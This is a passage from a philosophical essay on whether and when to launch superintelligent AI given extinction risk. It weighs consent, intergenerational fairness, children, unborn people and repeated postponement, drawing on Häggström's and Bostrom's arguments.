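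The critic seems right about a government that declines to fund AI research. A ban uses force, but governments often use force to protect third parties. Police officers who stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd haven't killed the patient inside, even if she dies on the way to hospital. She would have a serious complaint if the road was empty and the officers had been too careless to look. Likewise, people who die during a pause have a strong complaint if the danger was small or nobody used the time to reduce it.

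A company that launches can't use the distinction in its defence, because it would be creating a new threat. If the launch went wrong, the company would have killed people who never agreed to the risk.

### Asking for consent

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the case for consent with a taxi driver who sees a bridge lifting ahead of him and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. The driver at least asked his passengers, Häggström says, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

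A 78-year-old woman with a failing heart is sharing a taxi to hospital with an 18-year-old man, and the driver offers to speed. Arriving five minutes sooner might save her life, so she may have good reason to accept the risk of a crash. A decent driver would let the young man out first, but nobody can opt out of the extinction risk from an AI launch.

Medicine deals with such cases through informed consent, but the idea is hard to apply to a whole population. If each person can veto a project, any project that affects many people is effectively forbidden. Häggström accepts this objection and cites Hansson, who argues that anything weaker shouldn't be called informed consent because people lose the right to opt out. A rule that strict would have stopped much of the progress that made the world richer. There is also no obvious reason to apply it only to launches. If every 18-year-old can veto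 a launch, a dying patient could ask for a veto over the delay, and then neither launching nor delaying would be permitted.

Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he set the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population and criticised Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. Bostrom does warn that his models don't by themselves support any policy, but a reader could reasonably expect a paper about when to risk everyone's life to cover who should decide.

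If everyone voted only on their own expected years, the launch would lose a world vote. People around fifty have about thirty years left on average, and nearly two-thirds of the world's adults are under fifty. A national vote might go the other way. In the United States, nearly half of adults are fifty or over, and older people are more likely to vote, so a majority could accept the risk on behalf of young people at home and billions of people abroad.

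A majority also can't consent for the people it outvotes. If 60% of voters accept the launch, the young man who voted against it is still put at risk against his will. The best justification anyone can offer him is that he had an equal say in a decision that had to go one way or the other. The same justification applies to the woman if she loses, although Häggström's standard protects her less, because it requires a majority for a launch but not for a delay. He could answer that extinction is permanent, while voters can reconsider a delay next year, but next year will be too late for many people her age.

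Consenting to one launch also doesn't mean consenting to a series of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk that a person would accept from continued AI development, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every launch carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 launches. Voters would need to know whether they were being asked to accept the risk of one launch or of the whole series.

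### Who speaks for children

Nearly 30% of the world's people are under 18, and most elections exclude them, though they have the most years to lose. At a 40% risk of extinction, a 10-year-old with 70 years left would lose 28 expected years.

One solution is to give parents extra votes for their children. If every child had a vote, cast in the child's interests, the share of voters with more than about thirty years left would rise from nearly two-thirds to about three-quarters. Many parents wouldn't have to choose between their own interests and their children's. For example, a parent in her late forties has about thirty years left, so she has almost nothing to gain or lose from this launch herself.

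Another approach applies the rules for medical consent. Parents can agree to a dangerous operation for a child if it is in the child's own interest, but rules for medical research generally don't let them accept more than a small risk for the sake of other patients. By that standard, a guardian could not accept a 40% risk for the 10-year-old, but could accept up to 22%, the level at which the child's expected years are the same with or without the launch. This seems a better test than a vote, because adults can't outnumber the child. But it gives no weight to anyone else's interests, so in effect the youngest person can veto the launch.

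At 78, the child would probably wish that somebody would launch, but by then he would have lived another sixty-eight years and would be risking only the ten or so he had left. If he accepted the risk on behalf of his younger self, he would be giving away years he had already lived safely.

### Killing 97% to save the rest

Bostrom suggests that the extinction risk can stand for the share of people who die, and one of his LessWrong readers used this to attack the whole method. The reader imagined an AI that offers to kill 97% of humanity at once and give the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years. In Bostrom's simplest model, this offer is worth exactly as much as a gamble with a 97% risk that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the offer monstrous, so the reader concluded that the gamble must be monstrous too.

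The reader applied the same argument to the more careful models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date comes when it is still 32%, and the average person can then expect 774 years. An offer to kill 32% of people for certain, so that the rest could live as long as they would after a successful launch, would score the same in these models. For the 18-year-old and the 78-year-old, the equivalent offer is to kill 3.3 billion people so that five billion can live another 20 years.

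Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population could differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the two had the same results by some measure. He added that a lottery gives everyone the same chance beforehand but leaves them with very unequal lives, which matters to people who care about equality of outcomes.

His point about killing is sound for a government deciding whether to step in. It applies less well to the company that launches a superintelligent AI, since deploying one is hard to describe as allowing something to happen. His point about equality is also weaker than it looks, because extinction treats people unequally too, ending one life at 18 and another at 78.

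The reader's offer is a bigger problem for Frick's test, which can't distinguish it from the gamble if a fair lottery picks the victims. Rüger attacks the test with a similar case. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them weak. He will either shoot at the weak box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose occupants will survive behind stronger glass but be mildly disfigured. If we can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. On a scale where death is 0, a disfigured life 9.5 and an unharmed life 10, a hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain fires at the weak box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. Under Frick's test, he may then kill her. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what we owe her, and thinks the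 test allows many small harms to outweigh one death after all.

The case shows how the offer and the gamble can differ. In the offer, as in the glass boxes, some people die so that others can benefit, whereas nobody benefits from anybody's death in a failed launch. Someone can therefore refuse the offer because it sacrifices people and still accept the gamble, at least when it is a good gamble for each person who faces it. It isn't a good one for the 18-year-old. Even so, the reader's argument shows that expected years of life can't be the only thing that matters.

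The reader also thought the gamble worse because extinction would leave nobody to have children and carry on much of what we value. If 3% of people survived, there would still be about 250 million people to do so.

### Grandparents and grandchildren

Bostrom's claim that family ties between old and young roughly cancel out depends on how much each side has at stake.

Suppose the 78-year-old is the 18-year-old's grandmother. She gains eight expected years from the launch, and he loses twelve. If she values each of his years at more than two-thirds of one of her own, she will oppose it. He will oppose it even if he values her years as highly as his own, because her gain is smaller than his loss. If they care about each other equally, their combined preferences favor waiting.

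The balance shifts toward speed when the old have more to lose by waiting. In the timing model, where the prize was 1,400 years of life, the older person lost far more years from a four-year wait, starting at a 20% risk, than the younger one gained. A grandson who loved his grandmother even a little would then want to hurry. So affection within families generally strengthens the case of whichever side has more years at stake, rather than cancelling out.

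The number of relatives matters too. Two grandchildren can change the grandmother's mind if she values their years at a third of her own. A young man with four living grandparents like her would favour the launch if he valued each of their years at more than three-eighths of one of his. Bostrom also considers friendship but finds no clear tendency, because the very old have outlived many of their friends and the very young haven't met many people yet.

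He does find a small effect that favours waiting. If a prioritarian gives extra weight to the old because they have little time left, the people the old love also get extra weight, and those people are mostly younger. Häggström objects that the calculation counts only people alive now, although many of us also care about future generations.

Affection for the young can also change who has a complaint about delay. A grandmother who would rather wait has given up her objection, much as a patient can give up a place on a waiting list. But she can give up only her own. A childless widow of the same age may want the launch as much as ever, and she keeps her objection whatever other people's grandmothers decide.

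### People not yet born

Fair innings arguments compare the lives that people actually have, so they give no claim to people who would never be conceived because of extinction. If never being conceived counted as falling seventy years short of a full life, every couple who stopped at two children would have wronged the third child they didn't have. Contractualists have a similar difficulty, since there would be no such person to whom the extinction had to be justified.

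We might still think that extinction is far worse because it would end human history. Häggström shows how easily future people come to dominate the calculation. A one-in-a-million risk of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. If we also count the 10¹⁶ future people who might live on Earth, according to an older estimate of Bostrom's, the expected loss is ten billion lives. The reader who defended acceleration found such reasoning ghastly because it makes everyone alive today count for almost nothing. Häggström has some sympathy with the argument but considers it an impractical detour, since the danger to people now living is reason enough to act.

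The fair innings argument does apply to children born while we wait. Roughly 1.3 billion would be born during a ten-year delay. If a launch at the end of the delay caused extinction, they would all die before the age of ten or so, having had some of the shortest lives of anyone. A delay therefore has to reduce the risk enough to make up for exposing these children to whatever danger remains.

### Putting it off again

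Those children will also have reasons to wait. Suppose the risk stays at 40%, and each generation can launch or leave the choice to the next. Today's 18-year-olds refuse. Sixty years later they would like to accept, but the new 18-year-olds have sixty years to lose and refuse as well. The same pattern repeats in every later generation.

With a prize of 20 years, this isn't a mistake, because a newborn can expect 80 years if nobody ever launches and only 60 if somebody launches at once. It would therefore be rational to choose, at the start of life, a rule that permanently forbids the launch. The woman who wants to gamble at 78 is then like someone who has drawn her pension for years and now wants the scheme closed. She can fairly object that nobody refrained from launching for her sake, because no such AI existed when she was 18.

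With a prize of 1,400 years, the same pattern of endless postponement would be a disaster, because each newborn would give up 840 expected years for about 80. Bostrom worries about this, and compares it to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not today". Ordinary discounting of the future would explain the swimmer's reluctance only if the rate were about 50% a minute.

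Bostrom's own model avoids this flaw because it assumes that safety work reduces the risk during the delay. From a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. A year later the risk is 45% and the best delay is 8.4 years, so the recommended date doesn't change. One reader objected that if the best delay is three years today, it should still be three years next year, because the people alive then will have the same life expectancy. That would be true if safety work stalled, or if more powerful systems kept bringing new dangers as fast as researchers removed the old ones.

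The kind of pause also matters. Bostrom points out that if the leading company uses its head start for more safety work, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, and a strictly enforced worldwide ban could become permanent, because AI development couldn't continue anywhere else.

A society could guard against endless delay by agreeing in advance to launch once the risk fell to a set level. With a prize of 20 years, a newborn breaks even at a 20% risk, so below that level people of every age would do better with a launch than with no launch at all. The young might still prefer to wait another year for a slightly lower risk. By the time the risk reached the agreed level, many of those who made the agreement would be old and would want to keep it. They would again need the consent of people who were then 18.
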